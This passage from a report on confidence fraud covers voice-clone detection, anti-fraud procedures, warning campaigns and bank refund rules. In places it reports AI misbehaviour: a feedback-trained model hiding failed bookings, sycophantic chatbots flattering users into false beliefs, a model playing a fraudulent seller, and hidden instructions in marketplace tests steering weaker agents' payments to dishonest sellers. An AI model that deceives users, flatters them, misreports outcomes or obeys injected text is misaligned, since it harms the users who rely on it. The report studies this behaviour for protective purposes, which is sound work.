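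Lawful companies could use chatbots to cool out customers who have justified complaints. Goffman observed that a manager may listen patiently because a complaint often weakens once the customer has fully expressed it. A chatbot can listen for as long as the customer wants to talk. If it cannot give a refund or reach anyone who can, a customer soothed by its sympathy may lose money he is owed. A false assurance like the one ChatGPT gave Brooks would do more harm.

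A kind reply is harmless if the company also deals with the complaint. The risk grows if the company trains its chatbot on satisfaction ratings, since the experiments on user feedback produced a model that hid failed bookings. But those experiments did not involve complaints. To measure the problem, researchers would need to know which complaints were justified and what each customer eventually received.

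AI could also help victims talk about what happened. A person can describe a loss to a chatbot at any hour without facing a friend's laughter or a son who wants to take over her bank account. Cross's volunteers played a similar role, as strangers who told victims over the telephone that they weren't stupid. But her interviews were about human listeners, so they can't show whether victims would be as open with a machine.

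Goffman's account also suggests that talking might relieve a victim's urge to complain. The victim could then confide in a sympathetic chatbot instead of reporting the fraud to the police or the bank. A chatbot that named the right agency and helped the victim complete the form might make reporting more likely, since one reason people gave Gallup for not reporting was that they didn't know where to do it.

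Fraudsters have already posed as FBI complaint staff, and they could also set up a sympathetic chatbot that pretends to support victims. It could ask how much a victim had lost, which bank she used and whether she had told anyone.

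## Which personal defences keep their value?

Some defences against fraud depend on noticing a flaw, such as bad grammar, a wrong name or a strange voice. Others depend on following a procedure, such as ringing the bank on the number printed on the card before moving any money. A procedure can protect someone who has noticed nothing wrong, so better fakes should weaken it much less than they weaken defences that rely on spotting flaws.

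### Which flaws can people still notice?

Good grammar is no longer much help in judging who wrote a message, now that workers in scam compounds use ChatGPT. Getting a name wrong is also a weak warning sign, since people in the seven-day experiment forgave an LLM for forgetting one. Refusing a video call is still suspicious, but accepting one proves little now that compound workers use face-swapping software on short calls.

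The most useful evidence on voices comes from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). In the study, 604 listeners heard clips of 220 people's real voices and of clones made with a commercial service. One group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. They said yes about 80% of the time when one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, but they rarely confused two real people with similar voices. A second group heard single clips and correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

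At those rates, a convincing voice is a poor reason to pay. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that a call from her grandson is fake. About 39 of 100 fake calls would sound real to her, as would about 67 of 100 genuine ones. If the voice sounds real, the chance that the call is fake falls only from 50% to 37%.

The clips averaged about five seconds. Listeners did better with longer, unscripted clips, so a cloned voice might be easier to detect on a long call. But a caller can keep the call short, and voice cloning has probably improved since the experiment.

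The listeners also didn't know the speakers. Knowing her grandson's voice may help a grandmother less than she expects. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time. Accuracy was between 60% and 80% in most of the studies the paper reviews.

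Training people to hear the difference between human and AI speech has helped little so far. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played 30 people about 12 minutes of speech labelled "human" or "AI". The listeners' brain responses to the two kinds of speech became more distinct, but they barely got better at telling them apart. In *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) found modest gains from teaching people specific cues, such as breaths and pauses.

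People do no better with still pictures. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people could only guess whether a portrait was real. Accuracy for video ranges from slightly better than guessing to over 80% for political speeches, where viewers often know the speaker well.

Anyone who does notice a flaw should still act on it. The danger is in treating a message without flaws as safe.

### Mrs Vooght's letter to the magistrate

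Checking a story can also fail. In The Appendix, Whitaker describes a Spanish Prisoner letter sent to George and Mary Sophia Vooght of Cricklewood, London. "Alvaro de Guzman" wrote that he was serving twelve years in prison in Murcia and wanted an English home for his daughter, Amelia. He claimed that his late wife, Mary, was a relative of Mr Vooght. Mr Vooght did have a sister called Mary, whom he had not seen for many years, so he had his wife write back offering to take the girl. Guzman then asked for £200, payable to a chaplain called Jose Roig.

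Mrs Vooght became suspicious and wrote to a magistrate in Murcia. This was a better check than Paul Webb's telegram, which went to an address the swindlers had given him. But the reply came from Roig, who wrote that he had been handed her letter, that Guzman had since died, and that he needed £115 to settle the estate. She sent the money. When a family friend later asked for an explanation, Roig replied that he was now in prison himself, for an offence he could not explain, and needed another £35 to bring Amelia to England. Mrs Vooght then went to the police.

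Whitaker suspects that the swindlers were postal workers who handled foreign mail. If so, they controlled the route to the address Mrs Vooght had chosen herself. A channel is independent only if the fraudster neither supplies the address nor controls the route to it. She could have asked the police or the Spanish embassy in London before paying. The reply was also a warning, because she had written to a magistrate and heard back from the man she was asking about.

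Whitaker notes that fraudsters now break into people's email accounts and write to their contacts. If a plea for money comes from a friend's account, replying to ask whether it is really him repeats Mrs Vooght's mistake, because the address is genuine but the fraudster reads the replies. Phoning the friend would avoid this.

### A cloned voice asks for money

In an invented example, a retired woman answers the phone and hears her grandson crying. He says he has caused a car crash and the police are holding him, and he begs her not to tell his parents. A "lawyer" takes over, gives her a number to ring if she has doubts, and says that $9,000 bail must arrive within the hour. After she pays, the "lawyer" calls again and asks for $4,000 in court fees, which he says will release her grandson and get the bail refunded.

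| What the callers do | Defence | How it breaks the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the grandson | Hang up and ring his usual number, or ask for a code word agreed in advance | They have his voice, but not his phone or the family's code word |
| Ask her to keep it secret | Tell his parents anyway | They may know where he is |
| Offer a number for checking | Look up the police station's number herself | The lawyer's number leads to an accomplice |
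| Set a one-hour deadline | Wait | The real grandson has time to ring back |
| Send her to the bank | Tell the staff what the money is for | They may have heard the story before |
| Demand $4,000 to release the bail | Never pay to release a larger sum | She loses $9,000 but not $13,000 |

None of these defences requires her to decide whether the voice is real. If the emergency is genuine, ringing her grandson or his parents delays her by a few minutes.

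Calling back and using a code word can still fail. A grandson may not answer his phone, and his frightened grandmother may believe a caller who says he is too upset to remember the code word. *RealityTest* (2026) includes a Reddit post with 846 votes that recommends code words, but the votes don't show that people use code words successfully under pressure. Combining several defences therefore makes sense.

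Companies can also require staff to ring head office on a known number before any unusual transfer. In 2019, according to Sun and colleagues, a British energy company transferred $243,000 after fraudsters cloned the voice of its parent company's chief executive. Such a rule would probably have stopped the fraud.

The rule against paying to release a larger sum applies too late to save the $9,000, but it would have stopped Mrs Vooght's first payment, because Roig was promising an inheritance. It also helps on fake investment platforms that charge victims to withdraw their money. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) describes a group of 2,388 cases in which this pattern is typical.

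A buyer can still lose a smaller first payment, even if it looks like a safeguard. In the simulated marketplace of *I Do Intend to Deliver*, a model playing a fraudulent seller considered letting the buyer pay $35 first and $35 later, and reasoned that this was "actually buyer-protective", although the buyer would still lose the first $35 on goods he had never seen.

### Do training and warnings work?

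Advice like this helps only if people remember it when they need it. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, tested a short lesson on 1,976 American adults. Some watched a three-minute video about investment fraudsters' techniques, such as promising huge returns and rushing the buyer. Others read the same information, and a control group got no lesson. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in each of several offers.

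The lesson cut the average rating for fraudulent offers by about 40%, from 5.4 to just over 3, and had a much smaller effect on the rating for a genuine offer. Six months later, the benefit remained only among people who had received a reminder after three months, who rated fraudulent offers 9.5% lower than the control group did. The reminder did little for the least financially literate third, and people who got it still rated the fraudulent offers above the genuine ones. The ratings were hypothetical, so they don't measure how much money the lesson would save.

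Researchers have found that people also need reminders to keep resisting misinformation. "Inoculation" teaches people to recognise misleading techniques before encountering them, and *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports that a booster session makes the protection last longer.

*Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of mailed warnings, run with the US Postal Inspection Service, among 2,253 people who had already fallen for a mail scam. Over four months, the warnings reduced the share who responded to another mail scam by five percentage points, or one fewer repeat victim for every 20 people warned.

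Repeated warning letters seem to have helped past fraud victims more than a single letter did. In *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization*, DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024) reported that one letter lowered the rate of revictimization by 8.6%, while a letter followed by five more mailings lowered it by 22.4%. Inspectors counted repeat victims from the return addresses on replies they had intercepted, so they would have missed anyone who lost money by phone or online. Even so, the warnings reached the people whose names end up on sucker lists.

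Workplace training has a weaker record. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation for eight months. The employer sent everyone simulated phishing emails. Employees who clicked saw a training page, or an error message if they were in the control group. The trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

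Which email people received mattered much more. Some emails drew clicks from 1–2% of recipients and others from as many as 30%. Most people also ignored the lesson, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail a later test, although they may have been more careful to begin with.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) looks more encouraging. At an organisation with more than 1,300 employees, the failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. But the whole workforce took part, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Less tempting emails later in the year could have produced the same fall.

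Phishing courses mostly teach people to look for suspicious details, a defence that weakens as fakes improve. Teaching people to stop and think may stay useful for longer. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which mindfulness training protected people from phishing better than additional training in rules. That experiment predates LLMs, so it would be worth repeating with LLM-written emails.

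Another approach is to train someone who sees the payment before it is sent. AARP, an American organisation for older people, created a course called BankSafe for bank and credit union staff. Virginia Tech evaluated it over six months at about 500 branches. According to AARP (2019), trained employees saved customers an average of $865 each, compared with $70 for other employees, and reported more than four times as many suspected cases.

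Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that trained bank staff stopped nearly $1 million from leaving customers' accounts, 16 times the $54,384 saved by untrained staff. A single customer's $500,000 made up much of the trained staff's total. Without it, they would have saved about seven times as much as the untrained staff. Some of the money was probably at risk from relatives rather than strangers, because the BankSafe training covers both. The result still supports telling bank staff what a payment is for. This defence may be limited, though, because fraudsters often coach victims to lie about the reason or choose a form of payment that no bank employee sees.

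### Can an AI system give a reliable second opinion?

People who are too embarrassed to ask their families about a suspicious message could ask a chatbot. The evidence on chatbots' accuracy is mixed and somewhat dated. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, had nine LLMs sort 2,742 real messages into "scam", "clean" and "uncertain". The best got about 65% right, compared with 47% for answering "scam" every time. The task was hard because even experts couldn't tell from the text alone whether the "uncertain" messages were scams. The models were from the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generations, and current ones should do better.

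Accuracy at recognising scam scenarios also varies between systems, ranging from 63% to 99% in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026). In a separate comparison, Gemini wrongly flagged 351 harmless messages. People learn to ignore warnings when false alarms are frequent. Tools that listen to phone calls may instead miss scams, as LLM-based detectors often did in earlier research cited in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026).

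A chatbot's warning is a good reason to stop and check, but its approval is weak evidence that paying is safe. The user may have shown it only the fraudster's version of events, and moderation tools did not flag the friendly stage of a romance-baiting scam. It would be safer to ask the chatbot which organisation could confirm the story, then look up that organisation's number separately.

The advice gets worse if the chatbot tends to agree with what the user already believes. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled this mathematically in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. A simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she says which way she is leaning, and the chatbot looks at two facts and tells her one. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the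 false one. She reasons perfectly but assumes the chatbot picks a fact at random.

Each fact multiplies her odds by 1.5 in the direction it supports. Once she has heard twelve more facts for the false claim than against it, she is over 99% sure it is true. An impartial chatbot would give her a misleading fact in 40% of rounds. When she leans towards the false claim, a sycophantic chatbot can find a true but misleading fact to give her in 64% of rounds, because that is the chance that at least one of the two facts is misleading (1 − 0.6 × 0.6).

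Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was always sycophantic and could invent facts, half of the users became at least 99% confident in a false claim. Restricting the chatbot to true facts or warning users that it might be sycophantic lowered that share, but even both measures together did not eliminate the effect. Among warned users, a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth did more damage than one that made things up, because its bias was harder to detect.

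The study involved no real people, and its simulated user had no source except the chatbot. Real users can check other sources, and the results are a good reason to do so. An outside source gives them facts the chatbot didn't select, whereas they still depend on the chatbot's selection if all they have is a warning label.

Some people now also let an AI agent buy things for them. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested agents in simulated markets against businesses that wrote manipulative descriptions of themselves. It reports that the strongest models largely resisted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. Weaker models paid dishonest businesses more when the descriptions used ordinary persuasion. Hidden instructions in the text often led those models to send every payment to the dishonest businesses.

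*BazaarBench* (2026) gives newer agents a harder test, in which they both buy and sell for users, sometimes under deadline pressure. Until such agents prove reliable, a user can set a low spending limit and personally approve any payment to a new seller. The approval should happen outside the conversation with the seller, so that a deceived agent can't give it on the user's behalf.

### Which procedures help against manipulation by a chatbot?

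Calling back and using code words do nothing when the user already knows he is talking to a chatbot. Refusing secrecy helps only if the chatbot asks for it, and ChatGPT urged Allan Brooks to contact the authorities. The rule against paying to release a larger sum rarely applies, since most of these users lose time, judgement or relationships rather than a deposit.

Independent checking still helps, as it did for Brooks when he put his theory to Gemini in a new chat. But a second chatbot is only partly independent because it may have learned the same habits, and Gemini had encouraged him earlier. Asking the original chatbot to check itself is worse. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots in such conversations sometimes dismissed evidence against users' beliefs, and that they ascribed great importance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their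 messages. For a mathematical theory, it would be better to have a mathematician examine the proof without reading the chatbot's praise.

Telling someone about a chatbot conversation helps if that person has information from outside it. Brooks's friends had only his screenshots, so they could add no evidence. His brother, however, could judge a change in Brooks's behaviour without understanding any mathematics.

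Waiting before acting helps a user only if he spends the time away from the chatbot. When a phone scammer poses as a grandson, delay makes the scam more likely to fail because the real grandson may ring back. A user who keeps chatting while he waits gives the chatbot more chances to answer his doubts, so he would do better to close the app, sleep, and talk to someone else before acting on its advice.

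Recognising sycophancy is a less reliable defence. Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him, but carried on. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users resented the flattery, while others valued it as support. A user could instead decide in advance which actions always need outside advice, such as leaving a job, stopping medication or spending more than a set amount. This protection would not depend on noticing the flattery.

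## Which institutional defences worked against earlier frauds, and do they still work?

Careful habits protect only the people who remember them under pressure. Institutions can protect the others by cutting fraudsters off from something they need, such as the post, a bank account or police who tolerate them.

### Cutting off the mail

On 11 December 1894, the US Postmaster General issued a fraud order against Richard Sears's mail-order business in Chicago. Sears was thirty-one, had more than a hundred employees, and went on to build up Sears, Roebuck & Co. The order blocked the firm's outgoing letters. The Post Office would also return any letter addressed to the firm to its sender, with a publicly shaming mark such as the "FRAUDULENT" stamp on a surviving envelope from 1906.

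According to Balleisen, a fraud order was a far greater threat to a business than a lawsuit or even a criminal prosecution. To prove fraud in court, an accuser had to show that the seller had knowingly made a false statement about existing facts and meant to mislead, and that the buyer had relied on the statement and taken reasonable care to check it. A good lawyer could attack any of these points while the seller went on trading. A fraud order immediately cut off the seller's incoming orders and payments, and it warned every customer who wrote in.

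Sears got the fraud order against him lifted, and his company grew enormously. He had been selling real goods, although he struggled to fill all his customers' orders, so the case shows how badly a fraud order could hurt a firm capable of lasting success. Other firms complained that fraud orders denied them due process, meaning a fair chance to answer an accusation before the government punished them. Many lawyers agreed, and antifraud agencies had to adopt more formal procedures. Balleisen finds that these slowed the agencies' pursuit of real cheats. Holding a hearing before issuing an order protects honest firms, but it also gives swindlers time to collect their money and change their names.

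AI developers now use a similar power when they ban an account. They can act within minutes and without a court, and the ban removes a tool the fraudster was using. OpenAI has reported disrupting more than forty networks, but that count doesn't measure how much fraud the bans prevent.

Banning a scammer's AI account is probably much less effective than a fraud order. Sears needed customers to know his name and address, so he could not easily start again under another name. A scammer's victims never learn which AI account helped write the messages, and he can open another or run a freely available model on his own computer. Bans should work best against fraudsters who depend on one company's strongest model and cannot easily hide who they are.

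Bans can also affect innocent users. If someone pastes in a scam message to ask whether it is genuine, an automatic filter may mistake them for a scammer. A quick appeal to a human reviewer would reduce the harm without delaying the ban.

### Warning the public, and warning one victim

In 1910 an advertising employee at London's *Daily News* told the police about strange classified notices that people wanted to place. Detectives contacted the advertisers and found that each had received a Spanish Prisoner letter with instructions to reply through the newspaper. The police put up warnings about the fraud in post offices across the country. The Appendix notes that letters kept arriving, but this is weak evidence about whether the warnings worked, because they could not stop anyone in Spain from writing. They might have stopped people from replying, but nobody counted the replies.

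A post office was a sensible place for a warning, because many victims would go there to send their answer. But a general warning works only if the reader recognises her own correspondent in it, and someone who already thinks of Luis Ramos as a dying friend may not.

Since January 2024, agents in the FBI's Operation Level Up have traced cryptocurrency payments to find people who are still sending money to fake investment platforms, and warned them individually. By the end of 2024 they had reached 4,323 people, about three-quarters of whom did not know they were being defrauded. London police had done much the same for Charles Clark, the cycle dealer they reached before he paid.

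The FBI estimated that the operation had saved these people about $286 million, or roughly $66,000 each. That estimate depends on a guess about how much more they would have paid, and some would have run out of money or become suspicious anyway. Still, most of them were unaware of the fraud, so they must have learned something they needed to know from the calls.

The operation is small compared with the problem. The FBI's figures for 2025 imply about 61,500 complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud, roughly sixteen for every person agents contacted that year. Tracing software could find more victims, but a stranger claiming to be from the FBI also sounds like a recovery scammer, so anyone who gets such a call should check it through an independent channel.

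### The fix in Denver

Con men who worked from fixed premises needed protection. In Denver they bought it through Lou Blonger, a former saloon keeper, and his partner Adolph "Kid" Duff. According to Westword's *Phil Van Cise*, when a victim complained, detectives led him all over town but never to the fake stock exchange. The gang avoided robbing local people, so most victims were visitors who soon went home.

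Len Reamey, the insider who described the exchange to prosecutors, also explained how the gang divided the money. The roper got about 40%, the inside man 15% and the clerk 5%. Nearly a third went to Blonger and Duff. Reamey thought they kept 10% each and spent the rest on bribes. On a theft of $45,000, the amount taken from Norfleet, the bribes would have come to about $6,000. They let dozens of con men work the same streets every summer.

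Philip Van Cise discovered how far the protection went when he ran for district attorney in 1920. Blonger offered him $25,000 towards his campaign, five times the job's annual salary. He also asked Van Cise to at least agree not to set high bail for "stockbrokers", since a con man could pay low bail and disappear. Van Cise refused and won anyway. The chief of police then told him that any raid would fail because somebody would warn the gang.

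Van Cise therefore kept his investigation away from the police. He raised $15,000 from thirty wealthy citizens and hired former federal agents with no ties to the Denver force. They rented a room opposite Blonger's office, hid microphones in the office, obtained his telegrams and telephone records, and had a janitor bring them the contents of his wastebasket. Van Cise found two informers on his own staff. He fired one and fed false information to the other, and in the summer of 1922 he let it be known that he was going to the mountains.

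The raids began early on 24 August. Parkhill (1922) reported in *34 Held in Roundup of 'Bunco' Men* that one of the first targets was the office that passed on warnings of arrests. State rangers and volunteers made the arrests and took the prisoners to a church basement. Van Cise said that if he had used the city or county jail, "every crook in Denver would have known of the raids within five minutes". By the next day he had thirty-four people in custody.

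Even then, the gang nearly escaped. Somebody offered a juror, Herman Okuly, $500 to vote for acquittal. Okuly reported it, and later told three holdout jurors that he had handed in his $500 while they still had theirs. They changed their votes. On 28 March 1923 the jury convicted all twenty defendants, and most of the leading men got seven to ten years.

The prosecution destroyed Blonger's gang, which earlier complaints to the police had failed to do. We can't infer from this whether fraud fell across the country, because the same men also worked in Florida and Cuba, and others could have taken over their trade. But the case does show that the order of steps matters in a corrupt city, because Van Cise had to keep his plans from the police before evidence or arrests could do any good.

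The prosecutor's methods also carried risks. He held the prisoners incommunicado, and rich citizens had paid for the investigation. The mayor called the investigation a plot by wealthy stockbrokers against small competitors. His accusation was self-serving, but private funding makes it harder to prove that a prosecutor chose his targets fairly.

### Raids on protected scam compounds

The Denver Post (1923) reported a federal agent's view that no such fraud ring could operate without help from police and bankers. Scam compounds in Southeast Asia also need local protection, because a building with hundreds of captive workers is hard to hide. In May 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Karen National Army, a militia on Myanmar's border with Thailand. The Treasury said the militia leased land to scam operations, guarded their compounds and sold them electricity.

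As in Denver, the pressure had to come from outside. Thailand cut off power, fuel and internet connections to several border areas in February 2025, and local militias released about 7,000 workers over the following weeks. In October Myanmar's army raided a large compound called KK Park and detained more than 2,000 people. That month American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running forced-labour scam compounds and moved to seize about $15 billion in bitcoin. The company denied wrongdoing. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China.

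These actions freed many people from captivity, which is good whatever their effect on fraud losses, though that effect is harder to judge. Van Cise arrested the bosses and the men who ran the con on the same day. But the people found in compound raids are mostly workers, and the managers can reopen in another town or country. Owners should find it harder to recover from having their money seized than from losing a building.

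If syndicates automate their work with AI, as Gressel and colleagues expect, they could need less protection. A small team running LLMs from an ordinary flat doesn't need a militia to guard it. It would still need people to launder the money, and those people use banks and cryptocurrency exchanges that governments can regulate.

### Making banks pay

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into making a payment. They must normally do so within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. A confidence fraud paid by bank transfer is APP fraud. British banks distinguish APP fraud from unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment.

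The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half of the refund. The receiving bank's share was the larger change, because many big banks already refunded their own customers under a voluntary code, while receiving banks had generally paid nothing. A receiving bank now loses money if it lets criminals collect payments through mule accounts, which an LLM cannot supply.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compared the first year of the rule with 2023. The value of scam payments through Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, was about 21% lower, a fall of £73 million a year. Fraud also fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent, so the decline did not come from people sending less money.

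Banks with the worst records improved most. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by between 52% and 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23%. Frontier Economics sees this as a sign that the rule worked, because the worst banks stood to lose the most. That is plausible, and banks said in interviews that the rule had prompted or sped up many of their new controls. But a bank that has an unusually bad year will often do better the next year anyway, so some of the pattern could be chance.

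The rule took effect at every bank at the same time, so there are no banks without it to compare against. Frontier Economics therefore concludes only that the rule caused at least part of the fall. The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, was less careful in its announcement and attributed the whole £73 million to it.

### Why did reported losses rise?

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banking industry's trade body, seems to show the opposite. It shows APP losses rising from £459.7 million in 2023 to £484 million in 2024 and £576.4 million in 2025. Losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

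UK Finance counts a loss when the bank closes the case, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Investment frauds may take an average of 18 months to come to light, so many cases that banks closed in 2025 began before the new rule. To allow for this delay, Frontier Economics counted only frauds that victims reported within six months. This makes the comparison between years fair, but it leaves out most of the slow frauds that are closest to the big con.

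Delay cannot explain everything. People usually notice quickly when goods fail to arrive, yet losses to purchase scams rose by 20% in 2025. Cases of advance-fee fraud, which includes the Spanish Prisoner, more than doubled in the first half of 2026. The PSR (2026) also reports that refunds under the scheme reached their highest level so far in the first quarter of 2026. The early fall in fraud may therefore have been partly temporary.

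The type of fraud matters too, and UK Finance distinguishes two. In one, a criminal diverts a payment meant for someone else. In the other, the victim pays the person she intended to pay, who then cheats her.

| How the fraud works | Types | Losses in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The criminal diverts a payment | Fake invoices, fake executives, impersonation of banks, police and others | £139 million | 24% |
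| The victim pays the chosen recipient | Purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee fraud | £437 million | 76% |

Diverted payments made up more than half of losses in 2020. Banks can now catch many of them by checking whether the name on the account matches the name the customer typed. This check does not help a customer who has decided to invest with someone she trusts, because his account may well carry the name he gave her. UK Finance adds that such customers tend to ignore warnings. Their first payments are also often too small to look unusual, so the convincer that overcomes the victim's doubts often escapes the bank's software too.

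Better security elsewhere may also have pushed criminals towards persuasion. Online card payments in Britain often require a one-time code, and the average loss per case of remote card fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. Criminals responded by talking people into giving them the codes.

### Did the fraud move elsewhere?

The British rule excludes international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts. After several stable years, personal losses to APP fraud through international payments rose from about £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, although that growth began before the rule. The scheme also excludes transfers between accounts at the same bank, where the consumer group Which? (2026) reports a sharp increase in fraud.

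If fraudsters switched routes, the £73 million fall overstates the benefit. Frontier Economics calculates that the rule costs banks £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention and administration, which leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. If the calculation also includes an estimate of frauds that victims have not yet reported, and attributes the whole increase in international fraud to the rule, the result ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still expects a net benefit because fraud would probably have grown without the rule, which is a reasonable but untested expectation.

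The rule also excludes payments for unlawful purposes. A bank might therefore owe nothing to a man who thought he was paying to join a rigged bet, as many victims of the big con did.

### Singapore and Australia

Other countries have divided responsibility differently.

| Rules | Start | Who may have to pay | Does it cover authorised payments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK reimbursement requirement | October 2024 | The sending and receiving banks, half each | Yes |
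| Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework | December 2024 | A bank or telecoms company that failed in a set duty | No |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Became law in February 2025 | A bank, telecoms company or online platform that failed in its duties | Yes, once the duties apply |

Singapore's framework covers phishing, in which a criminal steals someone's login details and empties the account. The bank pays if, for example, it failed to send alerts, and a telecoms company may pay if it failed to filter scam texts. If both did their jobs, the customer bears the loss. Victims of romance and investment fraud are not covered, because they made the payments themselves.

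Singapore has a more forceful measure for them. Since July 2025, police have been able to order banks to restrict a person's account if they reasonably believe that she is about to send money to a scammer and that nothing else will stop her. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times. She can still ask for money to live on. The Post Office's fraud orders stopped a suspected swindler from receiving letters, whereas Singapore's orders stop the victim from paying. Such an order would have blocked Norfleet's $20,000 even while he still trusted Furey.

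Australia's law covers the companies that carry the fraudster's first message. Firms must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and face fines of around A$50 million for serious failures. The duties apply to an industry only once the government has designated it. A victim has no automatic right to a refund, but can seek compensation from a company that broke the rules.

### A rough test with national losses

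AI tools became available in all these countries at about the same time, so if AI alone determined how much people lost, losses should have risen in all of them. If the new rules mattered more, losses should have fallen in each country after it introduced them.

| Country | Change from 2023 to 2024 | A later change |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (APP fraud) | +5% | +19% in 2025 |
| United States (all online crime reported to the FBI) | +33% | +26% in 2025 |
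| Australia (combined scam reports) | −26% | +28% in January–April 2025, on one reporting site |
| Singapore (scams reported to police) | +70% | −13% in the first half of 2025 |

The figures fit neither explanation well. Losses fell in Australia and later in Singapore while AI was spreading, so easier persuasion does not necessarily mean greater losses. But Australia's losses fell before its framework became law, and Singapore's fell before police could restrict bank accounts. Losses rose fast in the United States, which has no general refund rule for authorised payments, but reported losses also rose fast in Britain after its refund rule began.

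Both countries with falling losses had already set up national centres where officials and companies share reports and try to stop payments quickly. The centres may have helped, but the fall could also reflect changes in which frauds were popular, how many victims came forward, or the price of cryptocurrency.

The totals are also sensitive to a few large cases. One victim in Singapore lost about S$125 million in 2024, out of a national total of S$1.1 billion. Without that case, losses would have risen by about 50% instead of 70%. The American figures cover far more than confidence fraud, and the Australian ones combine reports from several organisations. Refund rules can raise recorded losses, because people have more reason to report a fraud if they may get their money back.

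UK Finance blames part of the British increase on AI, which it says has created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals (City AM, *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*, 2026). The national totals can't confirm this, because banks don't record losses from AI-enabled fraud separately. A better test would follow similar payments before and after a rule that covers only some of them. Britain's rules have such gaps, so researchers could compare domestic transfers with international ones, as long as they also track criminals who move from one to the other.

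### Who bears the cost?

Banks object that they must refund victims while the companies that carry the scams pay nothing. UK Finance reports that 66% of APP cases in 2025 began online and another 17% through telecoms networks. But many of those cases were small purchase scams, and in the first half of 2026 online platforms and telecoms networks each accounted for about a third of the money lost. A charge based on the number of cases would therefore fall too heavily on the platforms. The banks still have a point, because a platform can remove a fraudulent advertisement before anyone sees it, whereas a bank sees only the payment. When UK Finance shared intelligence with one large platform, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent advertisements.

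Banks have paid no more in total refunds than before, because they refund a larger share of a smaller total loss. But the burden varies between firms. One firm's refund bill rose by the equivalent of 2.6% of its revenue, which could discourage small firms from offering payment services.

Another worry is that people will take less care if they expect a refund. Banks can refuse a claim if the customer ignored warnings or otherwise failed to meet a set standard of caution, but they have refused only about 3% of claims on this ground. This doesn't prove that customers are careful, because some banks say the standard is hard to apply. In a survey early in 2025, only 24% of people knew about the refund rule, so it probably hasn't made most customers careless. That could change as more people learn about it.

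Fraud checks also delay honest customers' payments. Frontier Economics found that banks now question or hold more payments, mainly risky ones such as transfers abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, but it found little evidence of serious wider harm. Because fraud is rare, even accurate software can stop more honest money than fraudulent money. To take invented figures, if a bank's software stopped 80% of fraudulent money and wrongly stopped 0.1% of honest money, then at the British rate of £116 of fraud in every £1 million, it would stop £93 of fraud and about £1,000 of honest payments. A short delay and a phone call may be justified to stop that fraud. Freezing a customer's whole account is much harsher, because she may be unable to pay her rent.

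The complaint about fraud orders applies here too. A bank or police force has to act before the money leaves, so it can't wait for a full hearing. It can still tell the customer what it has stopped, leave her enough to live on, and have someone else review the decision within a day or two. Regulators could also require banks to publish how many legitimate payments and accounts they block and how long they take to release them, alongside how much fraud they prevent.

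## What does the history of commercial fraud suggest when the manipulating system is a lawful product?

Banks and police can cut off a swindler because almost everyone agrees that he is one, but a respectable firm is harder to deal with. According to a review of Balleisen's book *Fraud* in The American Interest, Sears, Roebuck advertised a sofa and two chairs for ninety-five cents in 1889. The company described the furniture as "miniature" in small print but did not mention that it was for dolls. Most people would call this fraud, yet the company was real, the furniture existed and "miniature" was true.

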